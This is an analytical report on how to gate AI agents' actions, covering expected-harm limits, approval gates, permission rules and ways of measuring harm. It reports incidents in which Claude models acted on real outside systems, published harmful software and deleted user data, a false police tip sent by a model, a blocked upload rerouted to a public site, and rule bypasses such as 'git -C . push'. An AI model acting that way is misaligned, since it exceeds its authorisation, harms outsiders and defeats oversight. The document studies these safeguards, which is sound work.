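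The model assumes that all actions are equally risky, so it gives the share of actions to review but not which ones. A real gate would start with the riskiest. The model also minimises an average cost, which is weaker than a statistical guarantee about a whole episode. The main difficulty is finding the value of β. Darapaneni and colleagues leave readers the research problem of measuring it for a working customer-service agent.

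### Estimates that rest on judgement

The most obvious objection to expected-harm limits is that many of the inputs are guesses. In the cyber estimate, these include the split among the ten kinds of attack, the extra attempts, most of the success rates and the factors for release conditions. The robot limits have errors too, but other teams could find them by testing more volunteers, while the guesses in the cyber estimate have no experiment behind them to repeat.

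Murray and colleagues reply that a number is at least easier to refute than a word such as "significant". If a model predicts ten times the damage and that damage does not occur, the modellers have to revise it. To test expert review, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and the expert disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert, and spotting three planted errors does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

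A rough estimate can also support a firm conclusion if the conclusion would hold despite large errors in the estimate. Anterola and colleagues argue that the expected harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime damage. At their central estimate, the harm would still exceed $1 billion if defenders used AI to cancel out all the added phishing, malware, email scams and small-firm ransomware.

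The conclusion holds under each of these checks separately, but the errors could occur together. With the lowest damage figure, complete success for the defenders and a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, the total falls to about $0.55 billion. That combination is unlikely, since defenders probably won't stop all phishing, but the conclusion is less secure than it appears from the separate checks.

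Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that must stay under a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty gives it room to do so. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps. The same problem could arise with an agent that estimates the harm of its own actions, if its training rewards finished tasks and reviews delay them.

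### Small chances of vast losses

Expected harm can also depend almost entirely on the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose someone estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that an email will set off a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1,000, so a person should check every email if each review costs $3. If the chance is instead one in a trillion, the expected harm is $1 and no email is worth checking. No realistic amount of evidence could show which probability is right.

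The cyber estimate has the opposite weakness. Its four most serious kinds of attack contribute only $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion, because they are given very low chances of success and assumed to cause at most $10 billion of harm each time. A limit on the total would mostly control phishing. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk where extreme outcomes are possible, and they recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

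Regulators often avoid the problem by not relying on a plain average. Anterola and colleagues cite *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as recommending expected harm, but that paper mentions expected value only as one possible form of threshold. It notes that regulators more commonly set a maximum probability for each of several sizes of harm, at least for deaths. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit for an accident with 10 deaths is a probability of one in 100,000 per year, while the limit for one with 100 deaths is one in 10 million. The larger accident kills ten times as many people, but its permitted probability is a hundred times lower, so its permitted expected deaths are ten times lower.

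The designer of an agent could similarly add a harm limit to the review rule, so that the agent also asks about any action that could lose more than, say, $1,000. This would be sensible, but a designer who adds the limit accepts that expected harm is not enough on its own.

### How much expected harm to accept

A calculation can show how much harm to expect, but somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators copy limits from other industries, while others look at the risks people already take in everyday life or weigh costs against benefits. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

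The review rule doesn't always avoid this choice. It compares the harm with the cost of preventing it, which is fair only if the same person bears both. If an agent's email might embarrass a colleague, a user who doesn't check it saves $3 worth of time, but the colleague bears the risk.

The rule also gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar spent on prevention. British safety law has long given more weight to preventing harm, requiring firms to reduce certain risks until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under that standard, the agent would probably still ask the user about the $400 payment, since the $3 cost of asking is not grossly more than the $2 of expected harm.

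Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the acceptable level for large risks to the public, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. For everyday losses such as a misdirected payment, the acceptable level could come from a tolerance study.

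## The case for gating by kind of action

An agent might read its user's private messages without being asked. The user loses no money, nobody else sees the messages, and the expected harm is close to zero, but many users would still object.

People who favour gating by kind of action would check, before an agent acts, whether the user authorised the action, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it touches something off limits, such as a password. These checks don't require estimating how much harm the action would do.

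They also argue that a gate can check whether a folder of photographs has a backup, but can hardly find out what the photographs are worth to the user. Their worth barely matters if the user can restore them from a backup, and if there isn't one, the gate can ask the user, who knows their worth. Such a rule doesn't need a tolerance study or a model of the possible losses.

### Forbid, allow or ask

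In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a common design for such a gate, which they call an approval gate. It checks each action in three stages. First it blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions. Then it allows anything on a list of low-risk actions, to spare the user trivial requests. Finally, it sends all other actions to a person.

To draw up the lists, a designer sorts actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a mistake would do. The table shows some invented chores sorted this way.

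| | Little damage if wrong | Much damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Move a file to another folder: allow | Take a shop's website offline: ask |
| Hard to undo | Send a colleague a lunch invitation: allow or ask | Delete the only copy of a tax record: ask or forbid |

Most people would let the agent move the file. The invitation and the tax record are harder cases, and sorting actions by kind isn't enough to decide them. Huang and Zhou also warn that a gate with too few categories blocks safe actions, and one with too many is hard to maintain.

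The order of the checks matters when an action matches more than one rule. Suppose a user allows all emails to colleagues but wants the agent to ask about any email with an attachment. According to *Permissions*, a guide from the software company Docker, its agents check "allow" rules before checking whether to ask the user, as in Huang and Zhou's design. They would therefore send a colleague an email with an attachment without the user seeing it. Anthropic says its programming agent, Claude Code, checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so the user would have to approve the email. Both products check bans first, so a ban overrides any permission, however specific.

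### How current agents apply it

Companies that make everyday agents single out similar kinds of action for review. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it may hold an action for review if the action changes something in another service, could reveal private details or is hard to reverse. Its examples include sending a message, changing sharing settings and making a purchase. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*.

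OpenAI also offers personal agents called dots, which run all the time. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that users must pass a Face ID check for every purchase through a new payment service.

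Checking a $2 purchase as strictly as a $2,000 one wastes little. If the check takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs about 8 cents. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of choosing the wrong item, which would lose the user the whole price. If the user always notices the mistake, checking is worthwhile for any purchase above about $4.

Programming agents need longer lists because a single typed command can do almost anything. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic publishes a list of dozens of kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the rules into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people.

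Many of the rules depend on what the user has authorised. Claude may delete jobs it started earlier in the same session, but it may not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session began. A user can lift many of the blocks, but only by naming both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants Claude to "force-push", which means overwriting the shared copy of some code, must say so and name the branch it may overwrite. That consent normally covers only one action.

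Some actions stay blocked even if the user approves them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, relies more on where an action takes place. It works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A second AI model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other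 three.

In both programming agents, another model now does most of the checking that Huang and Zhou's gate would leave to a person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

### Which actions people want to approve

Pochampally and colleagues chose the five tasks in their OpenClaw study to vary in privacy, stakes and reversibility. They rated the stakes as moderate for the email to a professor and high for a task in which the agent worked out which version of an assignment to hand in. Yet the 20 students trusted the agent less with the email (3.10 out of 5, against 3.80) and were far keener for it to ask first. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not produce this reaction, and that it probably arises when an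 action is both irreversible and visible to other people.

The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot separate irreversibility from visibility. The comparison also has a problem, because they classed the assignment task as irreversible too, even though the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The students may have wanted to take the last step themselves. The students also thought the agent had done the email less well than the other tasks, which may have made them keener to see it first.

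*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions. Majorities would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrator rights (56.1%).

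Fewer people (23.4%) ruled out deletion, although 69.2% were less likely to permit it than other actions. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, and the researchers recommend that permission requests show whether the user can reverse the action. A backup can't undo the leak of a password, which may be why more people ruled out access to sensitive data than deletion.

Most practitioners (67.3%) were also less likely to grant a request that did not make sense for the task. A list of permitted actions can allow actions the task does not need. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee did not want.

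Yan tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules in advance about kinds of action. In this preregistered experiment (its plan was recorded before it began), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through one day in August 2026. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 overreached, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

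One group approved or refused each action. Another saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that overreached. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 97 of 245 actions (40%). The group that judged every action blocked 60%, and the group with the AI filter blocked 54%. Only the gap between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group late, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to about 11 per person but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

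The main weakness was that people mostly chose "ask", which left the decision until the action came up, and they then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. None of the necessary actions involved private information, so choosing "never" for it would not have blocked anything necessary. People could not have known this, because they wrote the rules before they saw the day's actions, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen it and otherwise answered the same way, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about the same as the group with the AI filter.

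The experiment gives little evidence that people are stricter about irreversible actions. In the group that judged everything, 12 of 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same number let it read their bank transactions. But the deletion was simulated, and people may be more careful with their own files.

### Bans alongside numbers

Robot designers also prohibit some kinds of contact, however small the force. A robot must never touch a person's eyes or larynx, and its sharp parts must never touch a person at all. No laboratory could safely test how much force it takes to damage an eye, and the injury might be permanent.

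Researchers sometimes propose limits for a part of the body they cannot test, rather than a ban on touching it. The Fraunhofer team's doctors barred tests on the neck muscle, but Behrens and Pliske still proposed limits for it. Limits can also replace a ban once suitable data exist. Thumm and colleagues used tests of skin damage to set SARA shield's energy limits for sharp tools. Some of the categories in robotics therefore seem to substitute for missing measurements, which fits the first view better than the third.

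Bans are also easier to enforce on a robot than on an AI agent. A designer can place a robot where it cannot reach a worker's head. To keep an agent away from the confidential emails in a mailbox, someone first has to work out which emails are confidential.

A regulator could also combine a list of permitted actions with human review that loosens in stages. Suppose it lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of products that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's prescriptions after it issues them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

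The short list limits how much harm a bad prescription can do, so nobody has to estimate the harm for each patient. But someone has to choose the numbers 100 and 500. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Whether 3% is low enough to stop approving prescriptions in advance depends on how bad the mistakes could be, so the designers of a scheme like this still need some idea of the expected harm.

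### When people stop reading the requests

Asking a person for permission helps only if they pay attention. Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

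Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do programming tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

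Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than on a real project. But practitioners describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default.

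Some users avoid the requests by granting very broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". This lets the agent run almost any program it writes, which in effect removes the gate.

People seem to look harder at bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that asking about fewer, larger steps would get more of the user's attention. Zhou and co-authors' checkpoint model is also meant to improve the timing of these requests.

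### Mistakes in sorting

An AI reviewer doesn't lose patience, but it still has to classify each action correctly. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they can do, compared its answers with those of three people, and then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent the doubtful cases to the user, missed tools fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

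Judging whether the user has authorised an action can be harder still. In tests of an earlier version of auto mode, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared copy. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

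A ban on one action may also leave other ways to get the same result. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, does not block the same upload written as "git -C . push". Agents may find such alternatives without intending to evade a rule. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt because the new destination was public, but a rule that covered only the internal drive would not have applied.

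Huang and Zhou accept that a gate may also pass actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. They would add further restrictions, including numerical limits on how often the agent can use a service and how much it can spend.

### The amounts inside the categories

Many of the categories also depend on amounts. Claude Code's classifier blocks "mass deletion" of files in cloud storage, so someone or something has to decide how many files that means. Anthropic mostly avoids this question for shared temporary folders, where the classifier blocks Claude from deleting everything that matches a pattern or is older than a certain age, but not from deleting a file by its exact name. This rule is easier to apply than a count, though it can block Claude from deleting two worthless files that match a pattern and still let it delete an important file by name.

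Reversibility is a matter of degree too. Restoring a folder may take a minute or a week, and a shop may charge 5% or 50% of the price to accept a return. A designer who puts an action in the "easy to undo" row has decided how much time or money the user should be willing to spend on undoing it.

Huang and Zhou also sort actions by impact, which is by definition an amount. Anthropic measured impact in past Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode than the experiment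 with testers, because users may choose different modes for different work.

Anthropic used the scale to study past sessions, not to approve actions. If a gate used it, somebody would have to set a cut-off, deciding for example whether an action that scores 6 may go ahead. For kinds of action that spend money or take up working time, a tolerance study could help set the cut-off. The agent could then make small purchases freely and ask before making larger ones, while a ban on sharing passwords would apply however little money was involved.

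## Whether harm from an agent's actions can be measured, and on whom

Even a gate that sorts actions by kind may need a number, such as how many deleted files count as a "mass deletion". Whether anyone can supply such a number depends on the harm. A harm limit like those for robots requires a harm that can be measured in units and people willing to undergo it in a test. A limit on expected harm doesn't need volunteers, but each loss must still be given a size. A gate that sorts actions by kind needs neither volunteers nor sizes for most of its rules, provided it can recognise what the agent is about to do.

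### Three conditions that force meets

Pain limits work for robots because force and the pressure it produces cause the pain, an instrument can measure the force at the point of contact, and an engineer can predict it from the robot's mass and speed before the robot moves.

Force meets these conditions well enough for an engineer to test a robot against a limit. It meets them only roughly, as the disputes over pain thresholds and the speed formula show.

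The table applies the same conditions to four kinds of harm that an AI agent can do.

| Kind of harm | Can someone measure it when the agent acts? | Does the measured amount cause the harm? | Can a gate predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, in dollars | Mostly | Mostly, from the price and refund terms |
| System damage | Partly, in files lost or hours offline | Partly | Only if it knows what depends on the system |
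| Privacy | Only the number of records exposed | Hardly | The number of records, but not what follows |
| Reputation | No | No measured amount exists | Hardly |

Financial loss comes closest to being measurable. A bank statement records a payment to the cent, and a gate can usually read the price before the agent pays. But the loss can differ from the payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the user's confirmation. If the user would have been happy to pay $6 for the eggs, the loss was $25.

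The same loss also hurts some people more than others. A mistaken $400 payment can be a nuisance to one person and cause another to miss rent. Pain thresholds vary too, but savings vary far more. A committee could account for this by setting the limit as a share of the user's bank balance. At 1%, the agent could lose up to $10 for someone with $1,000 and up to $500 for someone with $50,000.

Repair time is probably the best unit for measuring system damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files and fail equally often. One puts files in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The other permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to rebuild. An employer can convert those hours into money, but they are hard to predict, because the command that overwrites a file looks much the same whether the file belongs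 to a hobby website or a hospital's booking system.

A gate can count the private records an agent is about to send, but the count predicts the harm poorly. One test result that reaches a patient's employer may do more damage than ten thousand delivery addresses that reach a parcel company. The harm also depends on what the recipient does, which nobody can predict when the agent sends the file. A stranger may delete it unread or use it for fraud two years later.

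Harm to reputation is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on what other people come to think, and the same joke may amuse one colleague and offend another. A business can measure some of the damage afterwards as money lost when customers leave, but a person has no comparable measure for friends becoming less friendly.

### What researchers record now

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sorts harms but does not measure them. It presents AI models that review everything an agent did during a task and judge whether any of it was unsafe. It classifies each problem by where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. The ten categories of harm cover money, privacy, system security, reputation, physical harm, psychological harm, damage to public services, unfair treatment, misinformation and other harm to society,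 and harm from an agent doing its job badly.

The categories have descriptions but no amounts, so an unauthorised payment of $5 and one of $5 million both count as financial harm. One event can also fit several categories. An agent that deletes a hospital's appointments damages a computer system and a public service, and possibly patients' health. A committee that set a separate limit for each category would have to decide whether to count that deletion once or in each category it fits.

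Rabanser and colleagues go further and grade severity. They tested 15 AI models, partly on simulated customer service for an airline. A language model reviewed each conversation for violations of four rules: the agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge or refund the right amount, must verify the customer's identity, and must resist attempts to get round company policy. Each violation received a grade of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The team then calculated:

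compliance = share of tasks without a violation

severity = average grade of the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × severity

If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The product in the last line is the risk, which is the expected harm per task on this three-step scale.

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks and break a rule in 100 of them. The first misfiles a document each time, and each one costs $10 to fix. The second misfiles 99 documents and once permanently deletes a company's records, at a cost of $1 million.

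| | 100 minor violations | 99 minor violations and one grave one |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Severity | 0.25 | 0.2575 |
| Safety | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| Average loss per violation | $10 | $10,010 |

The safety score barely changes, although the second agent may have ruined the company. This is partly because the score is an average and partly because its scale treats the worst possible violation as four times as bad as a minor one, when here it costs 100,000 times as much. An average in dollars would show the difference, but only for harms that someone can express in dollars.

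Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. They treat any decline in safety as a separate warning and chart violations by severity. An evaluator who followed their advice would catch the second agent only if its grave violation occurred during testing. In the basic customer-service test, each model attempts 26 tasks five times each. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has about a 12% chance of appearing in those 130 runs.

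An agent can break a rule without harming anyone. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. An agent can also cause harm without breaking a rule, but the formulas don't count that harm because they include severity only when a rule has been broken. A language model grades the severity, which the team lists as a limitation.

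### Two definitions of harm

Grading severity presupposes some idea of what counts as harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use a counterfactual definition, under which an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. As a formula:

harm = average of max(0, Y₀ − Y₁)

If the agent takes the action, Y₁ is 1 when the person ends up well off and 0 otherwise. Y₀ is defined the same way for a default action, such as asking the user first. Taking the maximum stops benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others. If an action makes ten people in a hundred better off and ten others worse off, the average outcome stays the same, but the harm is 0.1.

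Under a causal definition, an action harms someone if it causes something bad for them, whatever would have happened otherwise. This definition usually agrees with the counterfactual one, but they can differ. For example, an agent might delete the only copy of a user's tax record an hour before a disk failure that would have destroyed it anyway. After the failure, the user is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so the deletion did no lasting harm under the counterfactual definition. It still counts as lasting harm under the causal definition because the agent destroyed the record.

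The choice of definition matters to whoever records the incident or pays for the loss. It doesn't affect a gate's decision at noon, because nobody knows then that the disk will fail. A company that wants its agent to look safe has a reason to prefer the counterfactual definition, since it could then argue that leaked data would have leaked anyway.

Under the counterfactual definition, the amount of harm also depends on which default the action is compared with. Say an agent pays a bill a day late, which costs the user $30. If the user would otherwise have forgotten the bill and paid a $100 penalty, the agent saved $70. If the agent could have asked the user, who would have paid on time, it did $30 of harm. For a gate, asking the user seems the natural default, since the gate can do that instead of letting the action run.

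Even a large experiment may not reveal how much counterfactual harm an agent does. Suppose 90% of users end up well off when the agent acts without asking, and 90% of a similar group do when it asks first. If the same 10% would end up badly off either way, acting without asking harms nobody. But if the 10% who end up badly off when the agent doesn't ask would all have been fine if it had, acting without asking harms one user in ten. The data fit both possibilities, because each user experiences only one of the two actions.

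In general, if g₁ is the share who do well when the agent acts and g₀ is the share who do well under the default, the harm lies between max(0, g₀ − g₁) and min(g₀, 1 − g₁). Bellot and colleagues use such bounds to ask what an observer can infer about an AI system's beliefs about harm, but their printed formula has g₁ where it should have 1 − g₁. For the example above, it gives a harm between 80% and 90%, which is impossible when only 10% of users end up badly off.

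The pain tests largely avoided this problem. The volunteer's hand did not hurt until the plunger pressed it, so the researchers could observe the same person with and without pain within seconds.

### Knowing what the agent is touching

On either definition, a gate requires information about what the agent is acting on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

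The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems then installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the session with stronger hints, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it largely continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

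Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems it had entered were real, though Anthropic's re-runs suggest this was partly luck.

Errors like these can defeat any of the three kinds of gate. A harm limit has no effect if the gate treats real losses as play money, and neither does a ban on attacking outsiders if the gate treats an outsider as part of the exercise. With an expected-harm rule, suppose that damage to a real system would cost $100,000 and a check by a person costs $30. The agent should ask for a check if the chance that the system is real is at least 0.03%, so even slight evidence that it is real would justify one. But if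 the gate relies on the agent's own estimate, and the agent puts that chance at zero, the calculated harm is zero and the gate allows every action.

The gate therefore needs evidence that does not come from the agent. A robot's force sensor gives the same reading whether the robot's software classifies the obstacle as a hand or a box. Anthropic tested one monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

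People can be misled in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July and largely accepted the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on those statements.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolating an agent is the software equivalent of fencing off a robot, and it has the same drawback, since an agent that cannot reach the outside world cannot pay a bill or answer an email.

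### People who never agreed to take part

The volunteers in the pain tests were healthy adults who had agreed to brief, mild pain, and DGUV warns against readily applying the Mainz results to people who are ill.

A tolerance study for AI agents would need a similar warning. Most people might hardly mind if an agent gave their address to a stranger, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. A limit based on ordinary volunteers would be too high for that person, and an agent may be unable to tell who is at risk.

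The harm can also fall on people who have nothing to do with the agent. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted the site's form on 18 July, saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

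The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. A study that relied on complaints would have recorded no harm during that time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar behaviour had "minimal real-world impact" in the cases Anthropic has found. That seems right for the tip, because the spam filter stopped it. But a tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic is also judging harm that its own model did to others. The police stressed in their statement that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

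None of this would show up in a study of what users will tolerate, because the user here was Anthropic, which lost nothing. An expected-harm estimate could cover part of it. If one false tip in 20 got past the filter and took up ten hours of detectives' time at $60 an hour, the expected cost would be $30 per false tip. These numbers are invented, but a police department could probably supply real ones. A family's distress would be much harder to put a number on. A rule that an agent must ask before it submits anything to the police would have covered the case without any estimate, and the third view is strongest for this kind of harm.

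Researchers could extend a tolerance study to outsiders by asking people how many mistaken messages they would accept from other people's agents. They may well accept almost none, since they get no benefit from those agents. A limit of zero would be unworkable, because almost every email affects somebody other than the sender. A more practical rule would let users raise the limit on losses they bear themselves, but not the limit on harm to others.

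Workers beside a robot are in a better position than the people an agent might write to next year, who are too scattered to send a representative to a standards committee. The workers may not have chosen the robot, but they can see it, and trade unions can help draft the standard.

### Substitutes for testing people

Researchers who cannot expose people to a harm may be able to estimate its size from the compensation awarded for it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay damages.

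Compensation is a natural measure of harm when the loss is money. Courts also award damages for injured reputations and breaches of privacy, so a committee could use their decisions to put rough dollar values on harms that have no unit. But these decisions cover only harms that people discover, trace to an agent and consider worth a lawsuit. Courts also set the amount after the harm has happened, and someone awarded $5,000 for a leaked diary might not have agreed to the leak for that sum.

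Incident records cover harms that never reach a court, but someone has to find the incidents first. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 records of test sessions for security incidents and found three. The search missed a set of records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

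These incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. Three incidents in 141,000 sessions is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The larger set includes many sessions that had nothing to do with security tests. Neither rate applies to an agent that handles office email, so a committee would need records from agents doing that work. Outsiders would also need a way to report harm, since the developer may not know about it.

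Simulated losses let researchers study harms that they could not impose for real. For example, volunteers could play people who receive an agent's mistaken messages. The agent's behaviour is harder to simulate than the press of a plunger, which is just as hard in a laboratory as in a factory, because the agent may respond to the fact that nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the test implies for real systems.

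Robotics researchers cannot ethically injure people, so they test on substitutes. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped sharp-edged weights on stand-ins for a trapped human hand. They ran 351 tests on pig dew claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks. Artificial hands would have raised no ethical problem, but they imitate living tissue less well.

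Pig and chicken tissue partly compensate for each other's weaknesses as models of the human hand. Pig claws are structured like fingers, but heat treatment at the slaughterhouse toughens their skin. Chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand, so it gives some idea of how more delicate skin would fare. However, chicken bones are a poor model because they are hollow.

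In a companion study, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined injuries to hands that are free to move away. They mounted pig feet and claws on one pendulum and swung a second one into it 720 times, at up to 2 metres per second. Nearly half of the blows cut the skin, and 19 damaged tendon or bone. Cuts were rare below half a metre per second, although the sharpest corner still caused them in about 17% of tests with the heavier of two stand-ins for an arm. Injuring a free claw took more than twice the robot mass and speed needed to injure a trapped one.

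The researchers could not tell which dents in the dead pigs' skin, if any, would have become bruises on a living person. Tests on a dead pig's foot also cannot show when pain begins. The team says that only comparative studies on human tissue can establish how well the results apply to people.

Tests of damage to computer systems can use a much better surrogate than a pig's foot, because deleting a row from an exact copy of a database has the same technical effect as deleting it from the original. An engineer can give an agent a copy of a shop's database, let it delete the orders and time the repair. If the repair takes 40 minutes and the shop earns $300 an hour, the same mistake on the real database would cost about $200 in lost earnings. The test leaves out anything the engineer did not copy, such as a supplier's system that reads the orders every hour.

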